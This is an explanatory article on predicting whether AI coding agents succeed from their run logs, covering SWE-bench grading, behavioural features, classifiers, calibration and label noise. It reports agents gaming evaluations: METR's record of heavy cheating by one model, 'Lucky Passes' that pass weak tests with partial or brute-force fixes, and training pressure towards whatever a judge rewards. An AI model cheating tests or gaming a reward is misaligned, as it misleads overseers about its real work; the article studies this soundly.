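# Predicting an AI agent's success from its behaviour, and using the prediction to select runs and train agents

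## Agent runs, their outcomes and the need for a cheap judge

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop. The model chooses an action, software carries it out, and the model receives the result before choosing again. A long task produces a log of dozens of steps or more. Researchers have begun to study how well they can tell from the log whether the agent succeeded, without checking the work itself. A prediction of success that takes little compute would be useful mainly for picking the best of several attempts at a task and for supplying the reward when a developer trains the agent. Most of the evidence comes from agents that fix software bugs, because one can often check afterwards whether the fix worked.

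### One run, from issue to patch

The scaffold, also called the harness, is the software around the model. It gives the model its instructions, runs the commands the model issues and returns the output. *SWE-agent* (2024), an early scaffold for coding, supplies a file viewer, a file editor, a search system and a component that manages the model's context. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a success rate measures the model and the scaffold together, so the same model in a different scaffold counts as a different agent.

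A trajectory, or run, is the full record of one attempt by an agent. Each step contains the agent's stated reasoning, its action and the result. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (Ayyad, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified example with three steps. The agent has read an issue, which is a bug report or feature request, that mentions the file misc.py. The agent opens that file and receives its contents. It finds a wrong comparison operator and edits the line, and the editor confirms the change. Then it runs the project's tests and finally submits a patch, a file that lists the lines to change.

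Real runs are less direct. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a run by OpenHands, an open platform for coding agents, on a bug in a library function. The function returned file paths with backslashes, although its documentation promised forward slashes. By step 20 the agent had written a script that reproduced the bug, and at step 23 it made its only change to the source code, a single line. It spent the rest of the 45 steps testing in various directions, and the patch was correct. A reader who already knew the right fix could have stopped at step 23. Any other reader would have had to rely on signs such as the agent reproducing the bug before editing the code, editing it only once and testing afterwards. Predicting success from behaviour assumes that such signs help distinguish successful runs from failed ones.

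An agent's claim that it succeeded is separate from the outcome. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends by telling the customer the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

### How SWE-bench decides, and why its method does not travel

The usual check for coding agents is *SWE-bench*. To build it, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the new tests on the code before and after each fix and dropped any case in which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks. The agent receives the issue and the code from before the fix, but not the new tests.

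The grader applies the agent's patch to the code and runs the tests. At least one test (about nine on average) checks the problem described in the issue, and a median of 51 more check that existing functions still work. The run succeeds only if every test passes, regardless of how the agent arrived at the final code. Much later work uses SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that human annotators checked. Its tasks are tidier than ordinary engineering work. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that the issues are clearly written and that an experienced engineer could finish around 90% of the tasks in under an hour. The tests also misgrade some runs, and these errors pass into any classifier trained on the results.

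Only about 2.5% of the original pull requests passed the filters. Some were removed for reasons unrelated to testing, such as installation errors, but the figure suggests that ordinary development work rarely comes with a ready-made check. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measure this more directly, using data from real use of OpenHands. They split conversations between users and agents into 151,837 segments, each running from a request to the agent's announcement that it had finished. They could tell whether the maintainers merged the resulting pull request for 6% of the segments, and how much of the agent's code survived in the final version for 4%. Neither measure tests correctness, and the other segments have no outcome label.

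*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen Team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, describes an automated pipeline that produces tests at scale. The pipeline accepts a test script only if it fails on the broken code and passes on the repaired code. Another agent repairs scripts that don't meet this condition. The Qwen Team concedes that meeting it shows only that a script runs and can tell those two versions apart, not that it checks what the issue asked for.

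Tests run quickly once they are set up, although slowness is the other common complaint about them. Each SWE-bench task needs its own sandbox, a packaged copy of the project with the right versions of everything it depends on. Epoch AI reduced the sandboxes for the 500 Verified tasks from 189 GiB to 30 GiB. Building them can take several hours, according to Inspect Evals' *SWE-bench Verified* page. Evaluating a 300-task subset then takes 15 to 50 minutes on an ordinary machine, according to the official SWE-bench documentation. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) still classes issue fixing as a task with an "expensive oracle", which seems fair for training, since every run needs a working sandbox when it is graded. But the stronger reason to want another judge is that nobody has written tests for most work.

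### Two uses for a score

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same agent can fail a task on one attempt and solve it on the next. In best-of-N selection, the agent makes N attempts at a task, a judge scores each one, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring attempt. This can only help on mixed-outcome tasks, where some attempts succeed and some fail. In the SWE-bench Verified runs that Wang and colleagues used, eight per task from two Claude models, 148 of the 500 tasks were mixed. The attempts are also the expensive part. Shi and colleagues report that one pass over SWE-bench Verified cost $715 to $935 with each of three frontier models, or roughly $1.40 to $1.90 a run. At that rate, eight attempts at a task cost about $11 to $15 before any judging.

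In reinforcement learning, the agent's model makes many runs, each run receives a numerical score called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make the actions in highly rewarded runs more likely. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common variant, compares each run with other attempts at the same task. In coding, the reward is normally the test result. A judge's score can replace the test result where there are no tests, or add detail where there are, because a pass or fail doesn't distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt. Training requires a more robust judge than selection does, because selection only chooses among runs the agent would have made anyway, while training shifts the agent towards whatever earns a high score, including behaviour that didn't appear when developers tested the judge.

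A third, smaller use is to score a prefix (the part of a run completed so far) and stop runs whose outcome is already clear. Shi and colleagues built their classifiers for this purpose.

### Four kinds of judge

Judging a run with tests requires no model calls. It takes little work if somebody has already written the tests and built the sandbox, but otherwise it takes more work than any other method. The tests check only what the agent produced, not the steps it took.

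A prompted language model can judge a run by reading it. This needs no training data or sandbox, so a developer can set it up in an afternoon. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) uses the usual arrangement. An agent attempted each of 150 SWE-bench Verified tasks eight times, and four OpenAI models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, then judged selected runs using a fixed prompt. The models judged 20 of the runs three times to check that their verdicts were consistent. Although setup is easy, each judgment takes a lot of compute because a large model must process a long log. When Wang and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 to fill in a checklist of 24 behaviours, such as insufficient testing or looping on a failed action, it took 17 seconds per segment on average.

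A critic is a smaller language model fine-tuned (trained further) to read a whole run and output a score. Wang and colleagues' critic has about 4 billion parameters and filled in the same checklist in 1.1 seconds, though they timed only ten segments, so the ratio is rough. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) uses a model with 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active at a time. The model answers YES or NO to whether the run resolved the issue, and the score is the share of probability it puts on YES. A critic takes little compute to use, but training one requires many labelled runs. Shum and colleagues found that critics trained on fewer than 5,000 runs could get worse at selection as the number of candidates grew. Each training run needed an outcome label, so tests were still necessary, but only for the training data.

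The lightest judge is a small classifier that estimates the probability of success from counts of things in the run's log. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (Banerjee and Raichura, 2026) uses twelve such behavioural features, including the number of steps, the fraction of steps that run tests, the fraction that show errors and the length of the longest string of identical messages. Its classifier is LightGBM, a program that combines many small decision trees. Shi and colleagues use LightGBM on several hundred features, including compressed summaries of the text, and report that it scores a run in well under a millisecond on one processor core. They can therefore rescore a run after every step, whereas using a prompted model that often would cancel out the savings from stopping early. The classifier also needs labelled runs, but it doesn't need a graphics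 processor for training or use. Its features may contain almost no information about the code, and twelve counts will not distinguish a careful-looking run that ends in a wrong patch from one that ends in a correct patch.

Human reviewers can judge well too, but nobody can afford to have them read every run of a training job.

### Ranking runs and stating odds

A success classifier can be good in two separate ways. It can rank successful runs above failed ones, and it can assign probabilities of success that match the observed success rates.

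AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which many papers call AUC) measures how well a classifier ranks runs. It is the probability that a randomly drawn successful run scores above a randomly drawn failed one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect ranking gives 1, and chance gives 0.5. Calibration measures how closely the scores match actual success rates. Of the runs that a calibrated classifier scores at about 0.7, about 70% succeed.

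Suppose an agent makes five attempts at one task. The first three pass the hidden tests and the last two fail. Three invented classifiers score them:

| Run | Hidden tests | Mixed | Overconfident | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| 2 | pass | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| 3 | pass | 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| 4 | fail | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| 5 | fail | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| **AUROC** | | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
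| **Calibration error** | | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.00 |

Three successes and two failures make six success-failure pairs. Mixed orders five of them correctly, so its AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. It gets the other pair wrong because run 3 passed with a score of 0.40 while run 4 failed with 0.60. Expected calibration error measures the gap between average score and pass rate within groups of runs, here those scored above 0.5 and those scored below. The upper group (runs 1, 2 and 4) has an average score of 0.73, and two of the three passed, so the gap is about 0.07. The lower group (runs 3 and 5) averages 0.30, and one of the two passed, so the gap is 0.20. Weighting the gaps by group size gives an error of 0.6 × 0.067 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.12. Real studies use more groups and far more runs.

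Overconfident ranks all six pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 1, but its scores average 0.97 when only 60% of the runs passed. Picking its top run gives a correct patch, but accepting every run above 0.9 also lets in two broken ones. Flat gives every run 0.60, which matches the 60% pass rate, so its calibration is perfect. But all six pairs are tied, so choosing by its score is the same as choosing at random.

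These figures are within-task AUROCs, which compare attempts at the same task. Published AUROCs often pool runs from many tasks, so a classifier can raise its score by identifying easier tasks, which doesn't help in choosing between two attempts at the same task. Banerjee and Raichura report an AUROC of 0.690 over 9,191 pooled runs. Those runs come from six agents with success rates from 15% to 43%, so part of the 0.690 may reflect differences between the agents.

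Good selection results alone are not enough reason to use a critic as a training reward. Shum and colleagues compared two early critics that improved best-of-N selection almost equally, by 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. One of them ranked runs less accurately, with an AUROC 0.095 lower, and had three times the calibration error. When each served as the reward in reinforcement learning, the better critic produced steady improvement, while training with the worse one became unstable and collapsed. Because this is a single pair and the worse critic was worse on both measures, the comparison cannot show whether ranking or calibration caused the collapse.

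A cheap judge is worth having only if it meets three conditions. The agent's behaviour must help predict success beyond what the task's difficulty already predicts. The prediction must be good enough to select runs and train agents. It must also remain accurate when an agent is trained to raise the score. The Qwen Team is pessimistic about this last condition. It regards every verifier, including hidden tests, as a stand-in for what the user wanted, and expects training to widen the gap between the two.

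## Turning a run into features and a success label

A small classifier works on a table with one row per run. Most columns hold features, which are numbers that describe the run, and one holds the outcome label. These values have to be extracted from a long, untidy log. The features limit what the classifier can learn about behaviour, and the label determines what counts as success.

### Counting steps

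Banerjee and Raichura derive their twelve features from simple text matching, which takes almost no computation. Their program compares each message in the log with lists of command patterns. It sorts steps into four categories (file search, file view, file edit and test execution) and leaves the rest uncategorised.

The invented example below shows what information those numbers keep and lose. An agent tries twice to fix the same date-parsing bug, and each step combines an action with its result. The short codes belong to a more detailed encoding, which the next part explains.

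| Step | Run A | Code | Run B | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | searches for the parsing function | S | searches for the parsing function | S |
| 2 | reads part of the file | Lt | runs the existing tests; all pass | Vp |
| 3 | edits the file | P | reads part of the file | Lt |
| 4 | runs the tests; one fails | Vf | edits the file | P |
| 5 | searches for code that calls the function | S | runs the tests; one fails | Vf |
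| 6 | reruns the failing test alone; it fails | Vf | reads another part of the file | Lt |
| 7 | reads part of the calling code | Lt | edits the file again | Pr |
| 8 | edits the file again | Pr | runs the tests; one still fails | Vf |
| 9 | runs the tests; all pass | Vp | searches for a related function | S |
| 10 | submits | G | submits | G |

In run A the agent submits after all the visible tests pass. In run B it submits with a test still failing. If the messages in the two runs have the same lengths, all twelve features come out the same:

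| Feature | Definition | Value for both runs |
|---|---|---|
| total_steps | number of messages | 10 |
| mean_action_length | average characters per message | 400 |
| max_action_length | characters in the longest message | 1,500 |
| file_search_count | fraction of steps that search | 0.2 |
| file_view_count | fraction of steps that view a file | 0.2 |
| file_edit_count | fraction of steps that edit a file | 0.2 |
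| test_execution_count | fraction of steps that run tests | 0.3 |
| action_entropy | how evenly the steps spread over distinct messages | 3.32 bits |
| consecutive_repetition_max | longest string of identical messages | 1 |
| unique_action_ratio | distinct messages divided by all messages | 1.0 |
| error_flag_count | fraction of steps that match an error pattern | 0.2 |
| step_velocity | fraction of steps at which the category changes | 0.9 |

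The five features whose names end in "count" are fractions. The entropy is the logarithm of ten, because all ten messages differ. In any run without repeated messages, the entropy, the longest repetition and the unique ratio provide no information beyond the number of steps.

No classifier can separate runs A and B with these features, however many runs it trains on, because both runs have the same feature values. Only step_velocity and consecutive_repetition_max depend on the order of the steps, and neither records whether a test passed after the last edit. The features also omit which file the agent changed and what it wrote there.

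### Joining each action to its result

*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) keeps the order of the steps by writing each run as a string of symbols from an alphabet of 13. Fixed text-matching rules assign the symbols based on both the action and the environment's response. The paper encodes 9,374 runs this way, from 19 agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

Three of the symbols are for locating code: Lb for browsing a whole file, Lt for a targeted read, and one for searching, written S in the example. Four are for edits: P for a clean edit, Ps for one that causes a syntax error, Pi for one that causes an import error, and Pr for a further edit to a file the agent has already changed. Four are for validation: Vp for tests that pass, Vf for tests that fail, Ve for a runtime error, and Vr for a script that reproduces the bug. E is for setting up the environment, and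 G is for everything else, including submission.

Run A becomes S Lt P Vf S Vf Lt Pr Vp G, and run B becomes S Vp Lt P Vf Lt Pr Vf S G. The last edit is followed by Vp in A and Vf in B, but both strings contain each symbol the same number of times. Mehtiyev and Assunção compare successful and failed runs by the share of steps that each symbol takes up, so A and B are identical on that measure too. The order helps a classifier only if someone turns it into a feature, for example by counting adjacent pairs of symbols or recording the result of the last test after the last edit.

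Recording the results of actions is useful even without their order. Mehtiyev and Assunção describe two SWE-agent runs on a one-line bug in Django, a Python web framework. Claude 4 Sonnet took 37 actions and GPT-4 took 36, so the number of steps barely distinguishes them. Claude made one edit without a syntax error and solved the task. GPT-4 produced 28 syntax errors, never ran the project's tests and failed. Ps would appear 28 times in GPT-4's string and never in Claude's.

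This encoding also needs only text matching and omits the content of the edit. A third run could match run A step for step, except that its second edit repairs only the case that the visible tests cover. It would have the same string as run A but would fail the hidden tests.

The same command can serve different purposes at different points in a run. An agent that reads a test file before any edit is exploring, but after an edit it may be checking its work. *AGENTLENS* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses rules that track earlier edits to sort steps into exploration, implementation, verification and orchestration, which covers bookkeeping and reasoning. Labelling terminal commands by tool alone put 70–80% of the steps in the paper's reference graphs into a single category. Five software engineers and two language models labelled 200 steps to test the rules. The annotators reached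 a consensus on 192 steps, and the rules matched it on 93.8% of those.

### One parser for many scaffolds

Text-matching rules written for one scaffold can fail badly on another. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) found that GPT-5.5, working in a generic scaffold similar to SWE-agent, made 0.5% of its recognised edits with the scaffold's edit command and 69.0% by running short Python scripts. A feature that counted only the edit command would record almost none of these edits. Claude Opus 4.7 used the built-in command for 37.0% of its edits in the generic scaffold and 92.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold.

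The commands that agents use also change between releases of the same model family. In the generic scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 used sed -n, a shell command that prints selected lines, for 6.9% of its file reads, while Opus 4.7 used it for 58.8%. Rules tuned on logs from an older release may therefore miscount actions in logs from a newer one.

Badertdinov and Golubev wrote a parser that translates such differences into a common vocabulary. It takes each tool call with its output and assigns four attributes:

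- the main operation, from ten categories such as searching, reading, changing a file and running tests
- the role of the target file, such as test file or ordinary source file
- the type of change, such as creating, editing or deleting
- whether a read opens a file directly or continues from an earlier view.

The parser processed 143,209 runs from SWE-rebench, a benchmark of tasks drawn from recent repository activity. The runs come from 125 agent configurations built on 117 models. Because the parser uses fixed rules, it can process this many runs without any model calls.

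They calculate six measures from the parsed steps, and two of these measures depend on the order of the steps. The first, consecutive repeated failures, counts how often an agent reissues a failing command immediately after it fails. The second, the unproductive tail, counts the actions after the last clean source edit or passing test, excluding the submission. In the invented example, run A's tail has length zero because its ninth step is a passing test. Run B's tail has length two because the agent makes its last clean edit at step 7 and then runs a failing test and a search. The parser also records whether a passing test follows the last edit, which is true of A and false of B, so a few simple rules can separate the two runs even though their counts were identical.

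Their audit gives a rough estimate of how often the parser is wrong. They sampled 500 tool calls from runs they had not used to write the rules and had six language models label them independently. A label became the reference when at least five models agreed on it. The parser matched the reference in 96.6% of cases for how a file was read and 82.4% for the main operation. Agreement was lower for the role of the target file (77.0%) and the type of change (68.8%).

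These percentages don't translate directly into error rates for an ordinary run, because Badertdinov and Golubev deliberately included many rare and ambiguous operations. The six models may also share mistakes. More importantly, the audit covered only single calls, so nobody has validated the measures that combine several steps. The unproductive tail depends on telling source files from test files, which is one of the parser's weaker points.

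The parsed features can also identify which agent produced the runs. Badertdinov and Golubev averaged eight features over each configuration's runs in half of the repositories, then looked for the closest match in the other half. They found the right configuration among 111 in 85.1% of searches, against 0.9% by chance. Some of this accuracy may come from differences between tasks, because the configurations did not all attempt the same mix. A single run will also identify its agent less reliably than an average over many. Still, features like these could let a classifier trained on pooled runs recognise a strong agent.

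Changing a setting can also shift the features. Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code took an average of 31.3 actions at low reasoning effort and 54.4 at the highest effort tested. A threshold such as "more than 50 steps" is therefore well above the average at low effort but slightly below it at the highest.

### Tags assigned by a language model

Badertdinov and Golubev's parser ignores the agent's written reasoning, but *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to read it. The paper's taxonomy, Act-ONOMY, has 10 broad actions, such as planning, evaluating and reflecting, which divide into 46 subactions and 120 finer categories. The model reads a run turn by turn, picks out passages that indicate a behaviour and tags each one at all three levels. It can consult a library of ambiguous cases that people have already settled. It produces a list of tags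 with supporting quotations, which a developer can use to compute shares or sequences of behaviours.

The tags can capture information that commands leave out. In one failed SWE-agent run on a Django issue, the agent wrote that it had made its changes, that testing them would be prudent, and that it couldn't run a Django server. It submitted anyway. A parser that looks only at commands would record the submission but miss these statements. Gao and colleagues checked 32 other SWE-agent runs for the same pattern, in which the agent recognises a limit and then submits. They found it in 4 of 16 failed runs and 1 of 16 successful ones, far too few to make it a reliable sign of failure.

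Tagging every passage takes a lot of computation because the language model has to read every turn. It assigned 2,289 tags across the 32 runs, about 72 per run. With the same computation, a developer could have had the model judge directly whether each run succeeded. The 24-item checklist that Wang and colleagues filled in with o3 is a shorter version of the tagging approach.

Human coders can mostly agree on the tags. Two of Gao's co-authors independently tagged 20 sentences and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.87 for actions and 0.72 for subactions, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Agreement between the language model and the main coder was 0.74 for actions and 0.71 for subactions. But those sentences came from research papers that describe agents, and the logs of real runs are messier. Gao and colleagues consider the ten broad actions good enough to compare profiles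 of the agents they sampled, but say that finer or diagnostic uses need more validation. Even with better tagging, a tag based on the agent's reasoning would show only that the agent wrote about, for example, checking its work, not that it did so.

### Embedding each step

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a neural network computes from text so that similar texts get similar vectors. A developer can embed each action together with its result and represent a run of T steps as a sequence of vectors, v₁ to v_T, without deciding in advance which categories matter.

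The runs differ in length, so a simple classifier needs some way to reduce the sequence to a fixed form. *Divergent Paths* (2026) includes two reductions as baselines for its trained model, Precog-RM. One averages the vectors:

v̄ = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_T) / T

The average ignores the order of the steps, so it has the same weakness as the counts. The other method groups similar steps within a task into K states and writes the run as a path through them, such as 3, 1, 1, 4. This resembles Mehtiyev and Assunção's string of symbols, except that an algorithm chooses the symbols. Each task has its own states, so state 3 on one task need not correspond to state 3 on another.

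Embedding a run means passing all of its text through a neural network, which takes more compute than text matching but doesn't require generating a written judgement. The embedding keeps far more of the content than any count does, but it is hard to inspect, and a classifier may rely on project names or vocabulary that happen to be associated with easy tasks. Changing one comparison operator can also decide whether a patch works, yet barely change the embedding of a long step.

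Richer input does not always give a better score. Sahoo and colleagues compared several ways of matching a run to known successes on the same task. Matching with embeddings from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large gave an AUROC of 0.701, while their own score, built from hand-written rules about stages and steps, gave 0.766. An embedding trained for this purpose might do better.

### Passing runs that look like luck

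Sahoo and colleagues studied how much passing runs differ in the work that produced the final patch. They took 2,614 OpenHands runs by eight models on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks. For each task, they merged several passing runs into a reference graph, in which runs share a path while their steps match and split where they differ. Because this required at least five passing runs per task, they could use only 47 tasks, with 1,815 runs, of which 1,136 had passed.

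They then scored each run against the graph for its task, leaving that run itself out of the graph. The quality score q goes from 0 to 100:

q = 0.25C + 0.25H + 0.18S + 0.12W + 0.10A + 0.10O

Each term is on a scale of 0 to 100. C is the share of the best-matching reference path that the run covers, S is the share of the reference's stages it includes, W is how closely the order of the stages matches, and A is the step-by-step alignment. O is the outcome, 100 for a pass and 0 for a failure. H is coherence, which is high when the agent moves from exploration to implementation to verification, and lower when it goes backwards or blindly retries an action.

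A Lucky Pass is a passing run with q below 47. Passing adds 10 points to q, so a Lucky Pass earned fewer than 37 of the remaining 90. Of the 1,136 passing runs, 122 (10.7%) were Lucky Passes. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1.

The cutoff is somewhat arbitrary. Sahoo and colleagues took the value that best separated passes from failures in a pilot sample, 46.4, and rounded it up. They had found that value using a different score, which had no outcome term, but they applied it to q. When they rebuilt the reference graphs under slightly different rules as a robustness check, the overall rate was 8.3%. It is fair to summarise the rate as about a tenth of passing runs, but not to read much into the decimal place.

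The 122 runs also have little in common apart from their low scores:

| Category | Runs | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Brute-force convergence | 42 | retried or went in circles until something passed |
| Incomplete implementation | 41 | made a partial fix |
| Minimal and unverified | 19 | made a short fix and ran no checks |
| Divergent but valid | 15 | took a sound but unusual route |
| Excessive exploration | 5 | explored for a very long time |

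The 15 sound but unusual runs are false alarms, and removing them lowers the rate to 9.4%. The brute-force runs are untidy, but "success" is the right label for them if the patch works. The 41 partial fixes are a more serious problem for training a classifier. Sahoo and colleagues attribute these passes to tests that don't cover the whole problem. If they are right, the label is wrong for about 3.6% of the passing runs. However, they infer that a fix is partial from rules about how little of the reference work the run covers, and they report no further tests of the patches, so these labels are doubtful but not shown to be wrong.

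One task, fixing a bug in the Requests library, accounts for 16 of the 122 Lucky Passes. In one of these runs, according to Sahoo and colleagues, GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a script to reproduce the bug but never edited the source. In another, GPT-4.1 took 34 steps without making an edit. Each SWE-bench task includes a test that fails on the unrepaired code, so a run that changes nothing shouldn't pass. Either the log or the parser missed an edit, which would be an error in the features, or the test result was unreliable, which would be an error in the label, and the two can look the same.

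Failed runs also vary in quality. Sahoo and colleagues found that 54.9% of them scored at least 40, which suggests that these runs took a reasonable approach but made a local mistake.

### Correct patches that fail

Tests can also reject correct solutions. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* gave this as a reason for creating the human-checked subset. Some of the original tests were too specific, and some had nothing to do with the issue. A test might require an exact error message that the issue never mentioned.

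Many faulty tests remained after the checking. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported an audit of the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that reject working solutions. That is roughly 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%. The share is probably lower among the tasks OpenAI didn't audit, since models failed those less often.

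A test that rejects correct patches doesn't make every label on its task wrong, because many of the patches it rejects are bad anyway. Weak agents rarely write correct patches, so few of their recorded failures are false. As agents improve, they write more correct patches, more of their recorded failures are false, and the same tests can give worse training labels.

### When the agent cheats

Sometimes an agent passes a task in a way that the task's designers did not intend, and the evaluators must decide how to label the run. The research organisation METR (2026) faced this problem in June when it measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold, and its estimate of the time horizon depended heavily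 on how it treated the attempts that involved cheating.

The trade publication R&D World lists METR's three estimates of the horizon. METR's usual rule, which counts cheating attempts as failures, gave about 11.3 hours. Counting those attempts as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, but this removed the data for several long tasks and left a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not regard any of the three as a robust measurement.

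All three calculations used the same logs. Anyone who trains a success classifier on runs like these also chooses a definition of success, even if only by accepting the test results by default.

### What a classifier learns from wrong labels

Wrong labels do the least harm when they are unrelated to behaviour. Suppose the tests pass a fraction α of truly failed runs and fail a fraction β of truly successful ones, and that these fractions are the same for every kind of run. If a run has a true probability of success p, a well-trained classifier will give it

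recorded probability = α + (1 − α − β)p

With α = 0.05 and β = 0.15, a run with a true success probability of 0.9 gets a score of 0.77, and one with 0.5 gets 0.45. The scores are no longer calibrated, but they still rank runs correctly, because a higher true probability still gives a higher score. A classifier trained on such labels can therefore still choose well among several attempts, though it needs more data to find the pattern.

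Random errors also make a classifier look worse than it is. If a fraction a of the recorded passes are really failures and a fraction b of the recorded failures are really successes, then

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − a − b) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

With a = 0.04 and b = 0.16, a classifier with a true AUROC of 0.80 appears to have one of 0.74.

Errors that depend on behaviour can reverse the ranking. Take 100 invented runs in which the agent submits without testing and 100 in which it tests thoroughly:

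| | Truly correct | Bad patches that pass | Good patches that fail | Recorded passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No testing | 30 | 20 | 0 | 50 |
| Thorough testing | 60 | 0 | 15 | 45 |

Thorough testing doubles the true success rate, but runs that skip it are labelled successful more often. A classifier trained on these labels will therefore give those runs higher scores. More data will make it more confident in this wrong ranking, and checking it against labels from the same tests will make the ranking look correct.

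Each source of error biases the classifier differently. If tests have gaps, the classifier learns to predict success for partial fixes and for whatever behaviour tends to produce them. If tests are too strict, it learns to predict failure on certain tasks. When the tests reject every reasonable patch, the task has no passing runs and drops out of within-task comparisons. When they require a particular function name, some runs pass and others fail because of the name, which step counts cannot capture. An embedding might capture it, and the classifier would then learn to look for the name.

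If runs that cheated are labelled as successes, the classifier learns to treat signs of cheating as signs of success. If they are labelled as failures, it learns to give lower scores to the kinds of cheating that were detected, but undetected cheating stays in the data as success. Discarding the suspect runs avoids both problems but leaves the classifier with no examples from which to learn to recognise cheating.

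A correct label can also mislead a classifier when the outcome doesn't depend on the run. *Divergent Paths* uses AgentClinic, a clinical benchmark in which an agent must reach a diagnosis. Models can often name the diagnosis from what they already know, so a classifier could separate right answers from wrong ones without reading the run. *Divergent Paths* therefore keeps only the tasks on which the success rate fell when the agent had no tools.

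## What separates successful from failed runs

Failed runs tend to be longer than successful ones. In *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues (2025) compared three coding agents on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite, and found that every agent took more steps on average when it failed. The gap ranged from 12.6% for SWE-agent on Lite to 82.5% for OpenHands on Verified, where successful runs averaged 54 steps and failed runs 99, counting each thought, action and result as a separate step. Majgaonkar and colleagues suggest that developers could save computation by monitoring runs and stopping the unpromising ones.

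Task difficulty alone could produce the whole gap in average length between successful and failed runs. The averages cover many tasks, and agents fail mostly on the hard ones, which take longer whether or not the agent succeeds. The gap therefore doesn't show that the shorter of two attempts at the same task is more likely to be correct.

### How difficulty makes failed runs longer

Suppose an agent makes ten runs on an easy task and ten on a hard one:

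| Task | Steps in every run | Passes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30 | 8 | 2 |
| Hard | 60 | 2 | 8 |

The ten successful runs average 36 steps and the ten failed runs average 54, so failures are 50% longer. Now let a classifier score runs by the rule "shorter is better". Ten successes and ten failures make 100 pairs. In 64 of them the success comes from the easy task and the failure from the hard one, and the rule orders them correctly. In 4 pairs it is the other way round and the rule is wrong. The other 32 pairs each come from a single task and are ties:

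pooled AUROC = (64 + 32/2) / 100 = 0.80

All runs within each task have the same length, so every pair ties and the within-task AUROC is 0.50. The rule only identifies the harder task. That might help someone decide which results to review by hand, but it doesn't help with best-of-N selection.

Real runs on the same task differ in length, so the example shows only how large the effect of difficulty could be. CoderForge-Preview, a public dataset of 413,278 coding-agent runs, gives an idea of its actual size. In one part of the dataset, a failed run contained more shell commands than a successful run 70% of the time when the two came from different tasks, and 53% of the time when they came from the same task.

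### The same task with different agents

Mehtiyev and Assunção could examine difficulty directly because their 19 agents attempted nearly all of the same 500 tasks. They first reproduced the usual finding that failed runs are longer than successful ones. This held for every agent, and the difference ranged from 14% (OpenHands with GPT-5) to 112% (SWE-agent with a 32-billion-parameter model). Every agent also took more steps on the tasks that fewer agents solved, as one would expect if difficulty explains the difference.

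The gap reversed in a comparison of runs on the same task, across the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not. Successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6, and successful runs were longer on 63% of the tasks.

This doesn't mean that working longer helps. Comparing runs on the same task controls for the task's difficulty but not for the agent's ability, because each agent attempted each task only once, so the successful and failed runs always came from different agents. If agents with stronger models also tend to take more steps, the successful runs will be longer even if the extra steps don't help any agent.

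Mehtiyev and Assunção found larger differences in how the agents ordered their work. They compared each agent's average behaviour with its success rate, using a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1:

- Agents that made their first edit later had higher success rates (+0.68).
- Agents that spent more of their first ten steps editing had lower success rates (−0.78).
- Agents that spent a larger share of their steps on validation had higher success rates (+0.50).

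Each of these correlations is based on 19 data points, one per agent, and the agents use models from several generations. Claude 3 Opus in SWE-agent edited immediately and solved 15% of the tasks, while an agent built on Claude Opus 4.5 first edited at about the ninth step and solved nearly 80%. Claude Opus 4.5 is a much later model and better at almost everything, so editing later may have contributed little to its result. The correlation with validation also has an exception in Trae, an agent running the Doubao model, which spent 0.1% of its steps on validation and solved 78% of the tasks.

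These correlations may not help at all to choose between two runs by the same agent. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that agents behaved similarly regardless of the size of the required fix. Claude 3 Opus started editing immediately on both small and large fixes, while OpenHands with Claude 4 Sonnet consistently waited until about step 9.5 to edit. If a feature has the same value in all of an agent's runs, its within-task AUROC for that agent is 0.50, however strongly it correlates with success across agents.

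Agents with nearly the same success rate can also work in different ways. Badertdinov and Golubev compared 60 pairs of agents whose success rates differed by at most one percentage point, and the two agents in every pair differed on at least two of six workflow measures.

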